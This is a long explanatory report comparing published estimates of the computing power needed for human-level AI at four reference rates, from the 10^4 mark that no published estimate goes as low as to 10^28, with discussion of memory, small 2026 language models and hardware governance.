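# How Much Computing Power Human-Level AI Needs: Why 10^4, 10^10, 10^22 and 10^28 Operations per Second Lead to Different Verdicts

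## What a number of operations per second says about feasibility

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can, not only one speciality such as chess. For decades people have tried to work out how fast a computer it would need. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who made the best-known early forecasts, estimated the human brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year in which computers would match it. Others have since made many such estimates, and *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists published figures from 10^12 operations per second (a one with twelve zeros) to 10^28. A gaming computer easily exceeds the lowest figure, while all the AI chips on Earth together fall short of the highest by a factor of about half a million.

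Whether human-level AI looks impossible, expensive or trivial therefore depends largely on one number. This report uses 10^4, 10^10, 10^22 and 10^28 operations per second as reference points, though no known publication proposes them as a set. The middle two are each six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from 10^16, and the outer two are each twelve. That midpoint is close to several common estimates for the brain. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives Kurzweil's figure for matching the function of every brain region as 10^16. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 127 people answered a question opened in 2019 about how much computing power it will take to match the abilities of the human mind. Their pooled forecast was 9.9×10^16.

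### Rates and totals

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures the total work in a computation, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a computer does that work. Confusing the two can put an estimate out by many orders of magnitude. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a US government project could carry out a computation of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it took as large a share of the economy as the atomic bomb or Moon landing projects did at their peak. Spread over 100 days, that computation would require about 2×10^22 FLOP/s, whereas a machine running at 10^28 FLOP/s would finish it in twenty seconds.

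The computation in that example is a training run. Most current AI systems come out of machine learning, in which a program works through a huge number of examples and adjusts its own internal numbers until its answers improve. Training compute is the total FLOP this process takes. Running compute is what the finished system needs to operate, and it is best measured as a rate, because a system that replaces a human worker has to keep up with one. Training can take as long as its owners will wait. The four marks refer to running compute. The two amounts can differ greatly. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train.

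Even a single chip's rate depends on which operations are counted, because chips perform more operations per second on numbers with fewer digits. The Nvidia RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gaming PCs that was the top of its range in early 2023. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, rates it at 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s, while *Structural estimates of human computation* gives 1.3×10^15. The two ratings differ by a factor of about sixteen, which is little more than one order of magnitude and small compared with the twenty-four between 10^4 and 10^28.

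### What is needed and what is available

"10^28 operations per second" can be good news or bad news. As a requirement, the rate that a human-equivalent system needs, it is terrible: nobody has anything like it. As a supply, the rate that some person or project has at its disposal, it is wonderful. With 10^4 it is the other way round. A supply of 10^4 is a toy, but if human-level intelligence required only 10^4 operations per second, a cheap household appliance could be as clever as its owner. The verdict on any budget depends on the comparison between the two quantities, and a logarithm makes the comparison easy to write down:

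margin = log10(supply / requirement)

A margin of 0 means the supply equals the requirement, +1 means it is ten times the requirement, and −1 means it is a tenth of it. Suppose the requirement is 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the brain. A supply of 10^22 FLOP/s is 10^7 times that, so its margin is +7. The table gives the margin for each of the four figures as a supply measured against this requirement. It also treats each figure as a requirement and gives the margin for one gaming card (about 10^14 FLOP/s) and for all the world's AI chips (about 10^22 FLOP/s).

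| Budget | As a supply, if the job needs 10^15 | As a requirement, with one gaming card | As a requirement, with the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | −11 | +10 | +18 |
| 10^10 | −5 | +4 | +12 |
| 10^22 | +7 | −8 | 0 |
| 10^28 | +13 | −14 | −6 |

One can also think of a negative margin as slowness. A computer that performs 10^10 operations per second can eventually do anything that a 10^15 computer does, provided it has enough memory, but it takes 100,000 times as long. One second of human thought would take about 28 hours at that speed, and more than three thousand years at 10^4. This is why definitions of human-level AI usually include a condition about speed.

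A margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the requirement, which is very uncertain. In October 2024 the middle half of the forecasts on the same Metaculus question ran from 6.8×10^14 to 4.3×10^19, nearly five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, allow four orders of magnitude on either side of their estimate for the brain and still give a 20% chance that the true figure lies outside that range. A margin of +1 or −2 is therefore too small to settle feasibility. The four signs in the table's first column are more reliable because they stay the same for any requirement in the middle half of the Metaculus forecasts, though a requirement near the top of the published range would make the +7 negative.

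Plus signs are also more reliable than minus signs. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), a shorter account of his work, Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when the only example is an old one further along the river. Counting its bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Likewise, more computing power than the brain-based estimate is enough, given the right program, but a machine that works differently from the brain might need less.

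So "the" requirement is ambiguous. In the replies to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a May 2026 forum post about limiting hardware for safety, the post's author treats the minimum hardware for an ethical AGI as an unknown physical constant, while a commenter treats it as a quantity that falls as researchers learn more. Both quantities make sense, but only the commenter's can be estimated from systems that people know how to build. From here on, each requirement is for a particular way of building the machine, since copying the brain's cells in detail gives a different figure from a trained language model.

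### A ladder of machines

Real computers give the marks some substance. The last column shows each machine's margin if the job needs 10^15.

| Machine | Operations per second | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64, a home computer of 1982 | 2.5×10^4 | −10.6 |
| Desktop PC of the late 1990s | 1.6×10^8 | −6.8 |
| Raspberry Pi 4B, a hobbyist's pocket-sized computer | 1.35×10^10 | −4.9 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 8.3×10^13 | −1.1 |
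| Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer | 4×10^17 | +2.6 |
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 2×10^22 | +7.3 |

The first three figures come from *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a forum essay on what computer would be too weak to be dangerous. The speed it lists for a late-1990s desktop is actually that of the Cray-1, a 1975 supercomputer that ordinary PCs had matched by then. Similarly, IBM's Watson ran at about 8×10^13 operations per second in 2011, and a single gaming card matched it a little over a decade later. Carlsmith puts the cost of the Fugaku supercomputer at about $1 billion.

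The RTX 4090 falls just short in this table, yet Byrnes gives 75% odds that a single PC with that card would be enough for human-level AGI at human speed. He thinks the requirement is lower, with 10^14 operations per second as a very conservative upper bound. The whole disagreement comes from a roughly tenfold difference in the requirement, not from the card's speed.

### Trivial, large project, impossible

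The three verdicts need definitions that somebody could check.

A requirement is *trivial* if hardware that one person can own can meet it. The boundary is currently around 10^14 or 10^15 operations per second, depending on how one counts a gaming card's operations.

It is a *large project* if it exceeds that but a state or a group of big companies could still pay for the machine and power it. Such projects range from a few racks of chips in a rented room to roughly the whole present AI industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, which gives the 2×10^22 in the ladder. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of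 the world's AI computing power, so together they could supply about 10^22 if they used it for nothing else. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and the chips that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks would draw more than 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. The upper boundary also moves, because the world's stock of AI computing power is growing. The stock tripled in 2025 and at that pace would grow tenfold about every two years, though Epoch AI doubts that the pace can last without dramatic changes in the economy.

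These labels apply to one system working at the speed of one human. Replacing the world's workforce would be much less feasible, and some of the best-known pessimistic arguments are about that goal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask whether AI could do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They judge that producing enough chips would be easy if the world needed about 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. A single artificial scientist that cost a billion dollars a year to run would be a feasible large project by the definition above, but it would be far too expensive to pass their test.

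*Impossible* means beyond the energy and materials that foreseeable technology can supply. This is weaker than "forbidden by physics". Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, the Landauer limit, but a computer could meet that limit and still draw more power than all the world's power stations produce.

The definition depends on what is "foreseeable", and people disagree about that. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses the claim, common among people who expect rapid progress, that a few years after AI takes over AI research the world will have molecular nanotechnology and Dyson swarms, which are clouds of solar collectors around a star. If that is right, the upper boundary should be many orders of magnitude higher. By contrast, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in an essay excerpted in OODA Loop's *Why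 AGI will not happen* that talk of AGI ignores the physical limits of computation. This report uses "foreseeable" conservatively, to include known kinds of power stations and chip factories, in larger numbers if needed, but not Dyson swarms.

### Memory, bandwidth and software

IBM's Watson and the RTX 4090 perform about the same number of operations per second, but Watson had 16 terabytes of memory and the card has 24 gigabytes, about seven hundred times less. A rate in FLOP/s doesn't reflect this difference, which can be decisive. If a computer can't hold the information it needs, or can't move it to the arithmetic units in time, those units sit idle. Eugene Izhikevich had too little memory for his simulation of a brain. Storing the strengths of its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, would have taken 10,000 terabytes. Carlsmith recounts that the program instead had to work out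 the simulated brain's anatomy again at every time step. Memory also matters at the low end of the range, where a list of 10,000 English words takes up 75,880 bytes, more than the memory of a Commodore 64.

The memory a human-equivalent system needs is at least as uncertain as the speed it needs. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) puts the brain's capacity at no more than 10^15 bits, assuming one bit per synapse. That is 125 terabytes, which would fill more than 5,000 gaming cards. Byrnes estimated 10 gigabytes or less. He reasoned that perhaps a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the sort of knowledge found in a language model. From the size of such models, he guessed that this part would compress to about 10^10 bits, and he multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex. He later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of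 Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised some 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes did not change his odds for the gaming PC, though 100 gigabytes is four times what its card holds.

People also disagree about bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. The RTX 4090 fetches about 10^12 bytes per second, so it can perform around 80 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Byrnes considers this bandwidth ample, because the card could read through 10 gigabytes of knowledge a hundred times a second, and a person thinking a thought surely consults only a fraction of what they know. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on brains and chips, objected in the comments that graphics cards reach their rated speed only on large batches of similar work, in which they use each number they fetch many times. One mind thinking one thought after another offers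 no such batches, so the card would need about one byte from memory for every operation. On that reckoning, a model with as many synapses as the brain needs about a hundred cards. Adding more arithmetic units wouldn't help, because massive parallelism can hide the delay in fetching data but not a limit on how much arrives per second, as Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*.

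Cannell's point about how the chips work seems right, but whether it applies depends on whether an AGI needs as many connections as a brain, which is unresolved. The difference is two orders of magnitude, which is small on a scale this long but enough to decide whether the machine is a home computer or a data centre. Carlsmith, like most others, assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate and counts only operations. Most of the estimates in the following sections do the same, so they tend to overstate what the hardware can do.

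Feasibility also depends on software, in which Carlsmith includes trained models as well as hand-written programs. Fugaku had a margin of +2.6 over his central estimate in 2020, but nobody had software that could have made it do the work of a human colleague. A positive margin means that the hardware is not the obstacle, but it is little help in estimating how long the rest will take.

### What counts as human-equivalent

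Writers who seem to disagree about the computing requirement are sometimes describing different machines. The Metaculus question *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019) accepts a full emulation of a brain, an AI that passes a strong Turing test (judges who question it at length can't tell it from a person), or a computer system that reaches parity with human intelligence. Each must run at roughly human speed. Carlsmith asks for a system that can do any cognitive task the brain can. Byrnes wants one that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he allows three years of refinement after the method becomes widely known. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have the strictest definition. Their AGI must perform nearly all valuable work, including physical jobs, at human cost or less. They therefore also require cheap, capable robots, and self-driving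 vehicles that replaced every human driver would not be enough to meet their definition.

A higher standard for AI doesn't always mean a higher computing requirement. When Byrnes wrote, the median on Metaculus was 3×10^17 FLOP/s, thousands of times his own figure, for a test he considered much easier. He tentatively explains this by the different methods the two figures assume. A language model like those of 2023, only far larger, might pass the Metaculus test by brute force, but it would take a lot of computation to run. He thinks no such model would match von Neumann. That would take new ideas, and a machine built on the right ones could need little computing power. Whether or not he is right about the ideas, a requirement means little unless one knows both the standard and the method it assumes.

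The bar for the rest of the discussion is intellectual work at human speed, with no robot body, except where a source sets another.

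## 10^4 operations per second: less than any published estimate

Ten thousand operations per second is about the speed of a 1950s mainframe. The IBM 704, introduced in 1954, could do about 12,000 floating-point additions per second. That is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, since the game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions. But the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power on the AI Impacts list is 100 million times higher.

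A small language model needs less than that, but still far more than 10^4 operations per second can provide. It writes one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token takes about two operations per active parameter (an adjustable number the model uses to produce that token). At 10^4 operations per second, a model with a billion active parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026, would take more than two days per token. A 75-word answer would take between seven and eight months. To keep up with human speech, at about three tokens per second, a model could have at most about 1,700 active parameters.

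Maciej Witkowiak's program Llama2.c64 runs a language model with 260,000 parameters on a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, with two megabytes of extra memory. The model was trained on simple children's stories and generates similar ones at roughly eight minutes per token. That is about 1,100 operations per second, much less than the 25,000 usually cited for the machine. The processor has no instruction for multiplying whole numbers, so each floating-point operation takes many simpler steps. At 10^4 operations per second, the same model would produce a token every 52 seconds. A slow computer can therefore run the kind of program behind today's AI, but only a version far too small to do a person's intellectual work.

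### The 286 and the home computer of 1995

The best-known claim that human-level AI could run on a very weak computer comes from an online conversation in late 2021 between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced AI. They were discussing how much better programs could get if hardware stopped improving. Yudkowsky says a superintelligence "can probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel processor from 1982, though perhaps with poorer fine motor control. He wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could never do better than AGI on a home computer from 1995, and he doesn't know whether getting fairly close to that would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

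Both machines are well above 10^4. A 286 running at 12.5 megahertz takes 7 clock cycles to add two whole numbers and 13 to multiply them, so it does between one and two million such operations per second. Floating-point arithmetic needed a companion chip, which took 100 to 200 cycles per operation, or roughly 10^5 FLOP/s. For the 1995 computer, *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* suggests a 90-megahertz Pentium, which can do at most about one floating-point operation per cycle, or about 9×10^7 FLOP/s. The 286 thus exceeds 10^4 operations per second by a factor of about 10 for floating-point arithmetic and 100 to 200 for whole numbers, and the Pentium exceeds it by a factor of up to about 9,000.

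Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim. The conversation does show why Yudkowsky distrusts the usual, much higher figures. He compares computation with energy: we know in some detail how people and computers use energy, and the amounts they use are almost unrelated. He expects that anyone who understood how an AGI works would find the same about computation. He also doubts that training huge neural networks is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, and thinks that switching methods often saves far more computation than speeding up a fixed one. He has specific ideas about better methods but declines to share them because he thinks publishing them would be harmful if they were right.

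This is a reasonable argument against treating the brain's computation as a minimum, and Carlsmith makes a similar point with his bridge. But it doesn't support the 286 in particular. If the brain is such weak evidence about the requirement, the requirement could also be 10^6 or 10^12, and we would need other evidence to choose between them.

### "Fast enough if only we knew how to program them"

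John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and invented Lisp, had a similar view of old hardware. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that "the computers of 30 years ago were fast enough" if only people knew how to program them, and noted that others disagreed. A reprint of *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000) dates the article's first publication to April 2000, so he was thinking of machines from between 1970 and 1977. Computers in AI laboratories then ran at very roughly a million instructions per second, so his claim is also about machines some hundred times faster than 10^4.

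McCarthy's reason was that when a program needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have not understood the intellectual mechanisms the task requires. His example was chess, where beating a world champion with the methods of the time meant examining 200 million positions per second. He expected that a better understanding would allow human-level play with far less computation. He was right about chess. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster strength while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

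Hans Moravec thought that this attitude had held the field back. He argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers' computers do. The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointing out that Moravec's examples were chess and the recognition of images, speech and handwriting. Many researchers had avoided those subjects because they seemed to need fast machines, and had chosen problems where they thought the shortage was of knowledge. Progress on Moravec's examples is therefore weak evidence about progress on the problems these researchers chose.

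Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. He said most of what makes people intelligent is unconscious and needs about 10^12 operations per second or more, along with terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He also said AI researchers had used slow machines because they had never had the money for a supercomputer.

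Later events mostly support Moravec. In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. The programs that eventually did were neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computation, and nobody has found a way to get similar results from a 1970s computer. This doesn't quite refute McCarthy, because his claim was about a program that nobody has written, but anyone planning around such a program has very little evidence to rely on.

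### Could a 286 see, and could it remember enough?

Two objections to the 286 don't depend on knowing how intelligence works. The first, which Byrnes relays from a commenter and finds plausible, is that a machine that sees in real time has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame. For a small black-and-white video of 320 by 240 pixels at 30 frames per second, three operations per pixel already come to about 7 million per second, several times what the 286 can do. Useful image processing takes more. A basic filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours takes nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, so the 286 would need 1.1 seconds for a single frame, which is longer than a ball thrown across a room stays in the air.

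But people don't see the whole scene sharply either. Human vision is best in a patch about one degree wide and poor beyond about five degrees from the centre. A program can similarly look at only one pixel in sixteen to find the ball, in which case the filter takes 0.07 seconds. Once it knows roughly where the ball is, it can process only a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which takes about 0.015 seconds. In 1985, engineers were working on sorting tomatoes by computer vision with hardware of about this class. The objection therefore doesn't rule out a 286 that tracks a ball, though recognising whatever is in a room is much harder.

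At 10^4 operations per second, the trick isn't enough. Even the small square would take nearly two seconds to process, and a machine that wanted ten looks per second would have only 1,000 operations for each. This matters only if the machine has to see, and the standard here is intellectual work without a robot body. Someone reading at 250 words per minute takes in only about 25 characters per second, which leaves about 400 operations per character even at 10^4. Taking in text is therefore not what makes this budget hopeless for a machine that reads and writes.

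Byrnes's own objection concerns memory. A 286 can address only 16 megabytes, however good its software. He suspects that the world is too complicated for 16 megabytes of knowledge to be enough, and that the chip is too slow to work out the rest as needed. He estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes, and later raised that to 100, which is 600 to 6,000 times what the chip can address. But these are upper limits, and they include a great deal that a competent colleague could do without. Sixteen megabytes holds about 2.7 million words of uncompressed plain text, or some thirty novels. Nobody has shown that this is too little to hold what an educated adult knows, though it looks small.

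The case against smaller memories is stronger. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* argues that almost certainly no program could turn a Commodore 64 into an AGI, which is the published verdict closest to the 10^4 mark. The machine's memory is too small for an ordinary vocabulary, or for a simulation of even a 10 by 10 by 10 block of particles, which takes about 72,000 bytes. The essay suggests that 512 kilobytes would also be too little for fluent language. SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that conversed in English, took up about that much space, knew fewer than 500 words and could talk only about toy blocks. In a later version, *Use computers as powerful as in 1985 or AI controls humans*, the author would gladly swap a modern PC for one with 512 kilobytes if that removed the danger from AI.

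All these arguments are about storage, but a slow processor can have a large disk. The essay on hardware limits itself warns that a Commodore 64 that controls a disk drive could do more than one that doesn't.

### Answers without computation

With unlimited storage, 10^4 operations per second would be plenty. The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), in which programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test because an intelligent person chose every reply in advance. Block used the example to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough to make something intelligent, since the machine only looks up replies.

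Looking up an entry in the table takes little computation. If the programmers arrange the table as a tree, in which each word leads to a list of possible next words, the machine follows one branch for every word it receives. That takes perhaps a few dozen operations per word, so a 1950s mainframe could keep up with a fast talker.

But the table would be too large to build. Suppose only ten different words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, which is a low guess. The questioner could then produce 10^100 different sequences of a hundred words, and the table would need an answer for each. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The programmers would also have to write all those answers in advance, which would take vastly more thinking than the machine avoids.

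Only practical limits rule out human-level intelligence at 10^4 operations per second. No theorem shows that clever behaviour needs many operations at the moment of answering, because a program can always look up stored results instead of computing them. But the storage this requires quickly becomes impractical. A 100-terabyte disk holds about 10^12 answers of a hundred characters each. With ten possible words at every step, that covers the first twelve words of the conversation, and each further word would require ten times as many disks.

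## 10^10 operations per second: an old personal computer

A desktop PC from 2003 with a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor could do about 10^10 floating-point operations per second at its peak, and a Raspberry Pi 4B does slightly more. Newer phones are much faster. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of adding a language model to a mobile game, reports that a Google Pixel 7 Pro, a phone from 2022, can process about 200 input tokens per second with a 600-million-parameter model. That works out at about 2.4×10^11 operations per second. If 10^10 were enough for human-level AI, a large part of the world's population would already own the hardware.

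An budget of 10^10 operations per second would be enough only if intellectual work needed no more than a hundred-thousandth of Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second for the brain. A honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses and a person about 100 trillion, so at the same rate per synapse the bee's brain does about 10^10 operations per second. Saying that this budget is enough therefore amounts to saying that a bee-sized brain could do a scientist's work if somebody designed it for the purpose.

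### How wasteful is the brain?

This is less absurd than it sounds, because something similar is true of chess. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, pointed out in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a brain much smaller than an insect's. People used to think chess used all of a person's intelligence, because playing it feels that way. Byrnes did a rough check and found Christiano's claim plausible. He guesses that a neural network like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program of 2017, has fewer than 50 million parameters, which is less than a twentieth of the number of synapses in a bee.

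The comparison is a little generous, because such a network applies each parameter to all 64 squares of the board. Evaluating one position takes 3 to 6 billion operations, so a machine performing 10^10 operations per second could evaluate only two or three positions per second. Christiano's point still holds, because other chess programs need much less computation, and the phone that ran Pocket Fritz 4 performed fewer than 10^10 operations per second.

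A chess program can match people with much less computation because it is built only for chess, while people play using abilities that evolved for other things, such as handling objects, planning movements and dealing with other people. Science and programming are also far too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain around them, so a machine designed for them might need much less computation than a person uses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a system no cleverer than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both.

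Christiano granted that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but said that nobody knows how much better. He guessed that AI could transform technological progress with a brain at least one order of magnitude smaller than a person's, and that two or three orders were plausible. If a human brain performs 10^15 operations per second, three orders of magnitude less is 10^12, which is still a hundred times the 10^10 available here.

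Byrnes is more sceptical that the brain is wasteful. When people propose a better way to organise intelligence, he usually concludes either that the brain already does it or that the brain's way is better. He thinks that leaving out smell and other abilities an AGI could do without would reduce the computation needed by perhaps a factor of two. He accepts that running the brain's methods directly on a chip, instead of imitating its cells, would reduce it further, and he illustrates this with video games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer who wanted a perfect software copy of it struggled to make the copy run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster than the original. Copies that were only good enough to play had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

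Byrnes puts this saving at maybe a factor of 100 for the brain, and says he offers no justification for the number. Dividing his upper limit of 10^14 operations per second by both factors gives 5×10^11, which is still fifty times too much for the old PC. The remaining factor of 50 would have to come from the brain being poorly suited to science. Byrnes thinks this factor is larger than the one for smell, but he doesn't know its size. So even Byrnes, who expects AGI to run on a gaming PC, gets down to 10^10 only by relying on a number that nobody can estimate.

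### Knowledge costs either space or time

Chess also requires unusually little knowledge of the world. A program can work out everything that matters from the rules and the position, whereas a chemist or a lawyer relies on a huge number of facts. To do their work, the old PC would have to store those facts and find the right ones quickly.

Jacob Cannell argues that a machine can't minimise both memory and computation. Compressing information saves space, but retrieving it then takes more computation. One of his examples is a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene in relatively few numbers, but a program has to use all of them to work out the colour of a single point. A table that lists each point separately takes up far more space, but a program can look up a point in a few steps. Cannell thinks GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is like the network because it uses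 all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, while the brain is more like the table because it has an enormous number of synapses, of which few are active at any moment. If he is right, Byrnes can't assume that an AGI would both store its knowledge in a few gigabytes and need as few operations as the brain.

Byrnes answers this in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing GPT-3's computation per token with the brain's computation per thought. He estimates that GPT-3 uses about 3×10^11 operations to process a token and learn from it. He then supposes that a tenth of the cortex does the same kind of work as GPT-3, using a tenth of 10^14 operations per second. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds, it uses 3×10^12 operations, ten times as many as GPT-3 uses per token. So the brain's large storage doesn't seem to save it any computation. Cannell replied that GPT-3's figure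 should be nearer 8×10^11 and that the brain's could be as low as 3×10^11, which makes them roughly equal given how uncertain both are.

The argument depends on a loose analogy between a token and a thought, and I don't see how either of them could win it with these numbers. Who is right hardly matters for the old PC, because even on Byrnes's lower figure, a machine with 10^10 operations per second would take 30 seconds over a step that he supposes takes a person 0.3 seconds. It is too slow to go through a memory the size of GPT-3 for every thought.

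It could, however, keep a large memory and use only a small part of it at a time. Mixture-of-experts models do this by dividing their parameters into groups, called experts, and using only a few experts for each token. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that stores 8.3 billion parameters but uses 1.5 billion per token, so 10^10 operations per second would be enough for about three tokens per second. *Millie 2* (2026) runs a model with 177 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 has, on phones that people already own.

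The extra storage does seem to add knowledge. *MobileMoE* (2026) compares three mixture-of-experts models for phones. The smallest takes up 0.68 gigabytes and answers 25% of the general-knowledge questions in a test called TriviaQA, while the largest takes up 2.75 gigabytes and answers 52%. Size isn't the only factor, since another model in the same comparison reached 40% with only 0.55 gigabytes, and the larger models may also do more computation per token. But if Cannell's trade-off is real, it is fairly good news for running AI on slow computers, because storage is cheap.

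### What a billion parameters can do in 2026

Small language models also provide direct evidence about this budget, because they have become surprisingly good. At 10^10 operations per second, a model with a billion active parameters generates five tokens per second, or about 225 words per minute, which is faster than most people talk.

*IronLLM* (2026), a report on a new family of small models, uses the same method to test several models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. The table compares the best score from those tests with GPT-3's, which OpenAI and others published in 2020 and 2021.

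| Test | Best model of 0.6 to 1 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (guessing gives 25%) | 56% | 44% |
| GSM8K: school arithmetic word problems | 86% | about 33%, after extra training on such problems |
| HumanEval: short programming exercises | 84% | 0% |
| TriviaQA: general-knowledge questions | 31% | 71% |

GPT-3 needed about 3.5×10^11 operations per token, so a computer running at 10^10 operations per second would take 35 seconds to produce each token. By 2026, models with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters easily beat it at arithmetic and programming, which weakens the conclusion, reasonable in 2020, that an old PC could never hold a useful conversation. These smaller models are still much worse at trivia, as one would expect if methods of reasoning compress much better than facts.

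The arithmetic and programming scores are for a model called MiniCPM5-1B in its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. In this mode it scored 36% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. That is five or six of the fifteen questions, roughly the same as a typical contestant. Its score on the 2025 contest was slightly lower, at 32%, so its performance doesn't seem to depend on having seen older questions and their answers.

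The old PC can do the mathematics, but more slowly than a good student. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, found that their 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 13,000 tokens for a typical AIME question. At five tokens per second, a billion-parameter model that wrote as much would take 44 minutes per question, while the contest allows an average of twelve.

High scores on contest questions are also a poor guide to general ability at this size. A 0.95-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues tested got 40% on the 2024 AIME but only 37% on MMLU, which is worse than GPT-3, and 12% on HumanEval, a test of simple programming. Few people who can answer contest mathematics questions are that bad at simple programming. Logic puzzles are hard for these models too. In the *IronLLM* comparison, the best score on ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house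 and owns what, was 29%.

Their most important weakness is in work that takes many steps. The 0.95-billion-parameter model scored zero on both SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a program can fix real faults in published software, and Terminal-Bench, which tests whether it can complete tasks by typing commands to a computer. These zeros may only reflect what the models learned in training, rather than a limit on what small models can do. When Zhao and colleagues trained their 2.5-billion-parameter model on long reasoning alone, it also scored zero on SWE-Bench Verified. When they added examples of working with tools, the score rose to 27% with almost no loss in mathematics, and the finished model reached 31%. A model with 7.3 billion parameters in the same comparison scored 0.6%.

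I am therefore wary of naming any task that a model of this size will never do. But the finished 2.5-billion-parameter model, which would run at only two tokens per second on this budget, scored 5% on Terminal-Bench. That is very far from a colleague who could be given a week's work. The evidence of 2026 shows that 10^10 operations per second is enough for much of what people once took for signs of intelligence, but nobody knows how to achieve human-level general ability with it.

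### If a home computer is enough

If somebody did find out how, governments could no longer prevent dangerous uses of AGI by controlling chips. They could conceivably regulate data centres with thousands of expensive processors, because there are few of them and they use a lot of power, but a rule covering home computers would have to be enforced in everybody's home.

Byrnes thinks it doesn't matter for governance whether the requirement is 10^10 or 10^14 operations per second. In either case an RTX 4090 gaming card would be at least roughly enough, so AGI would be abundant and ungovernable unless states resorted to surveillance on a totalitarian scale. When he wrote in early 2023, about 130,000 of the cards had been sold, apparently mostly to individuals. Phones are far more common, and according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones from Samsung,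 Google and Motorola can now run language models of up to about 4 billion parameters.

Byrnes also argues that if a gaming PC is enough for AGI, hurrying to develop it gains very little, because the world already has enough chips for a new method to spread everywhere at once. Some people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have argued that it would be safer to develop AGI early, before that many chips accumulate.

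One could still try to control the training of an AGI, since training may take far more computation than running the finished model. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that training is the part that matters. Byrnes expects the finished model to leak sooner or later, and anyone with a copy could then change its behaviour with a little extra training, which takes far less computing power than the original training. A leak within a period of years seems likely enough to me, but a delay of that length could still be worthwhile.

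A different objection is that hardware would still matter even if everyone could run an AGI at home, because data centres could run far more capable systems than a home computer with human-level intelligence. On this view, the balance of power between careless individuals and big, hopefully responsible organisations matters, and the absolute ability of a home computer does not.

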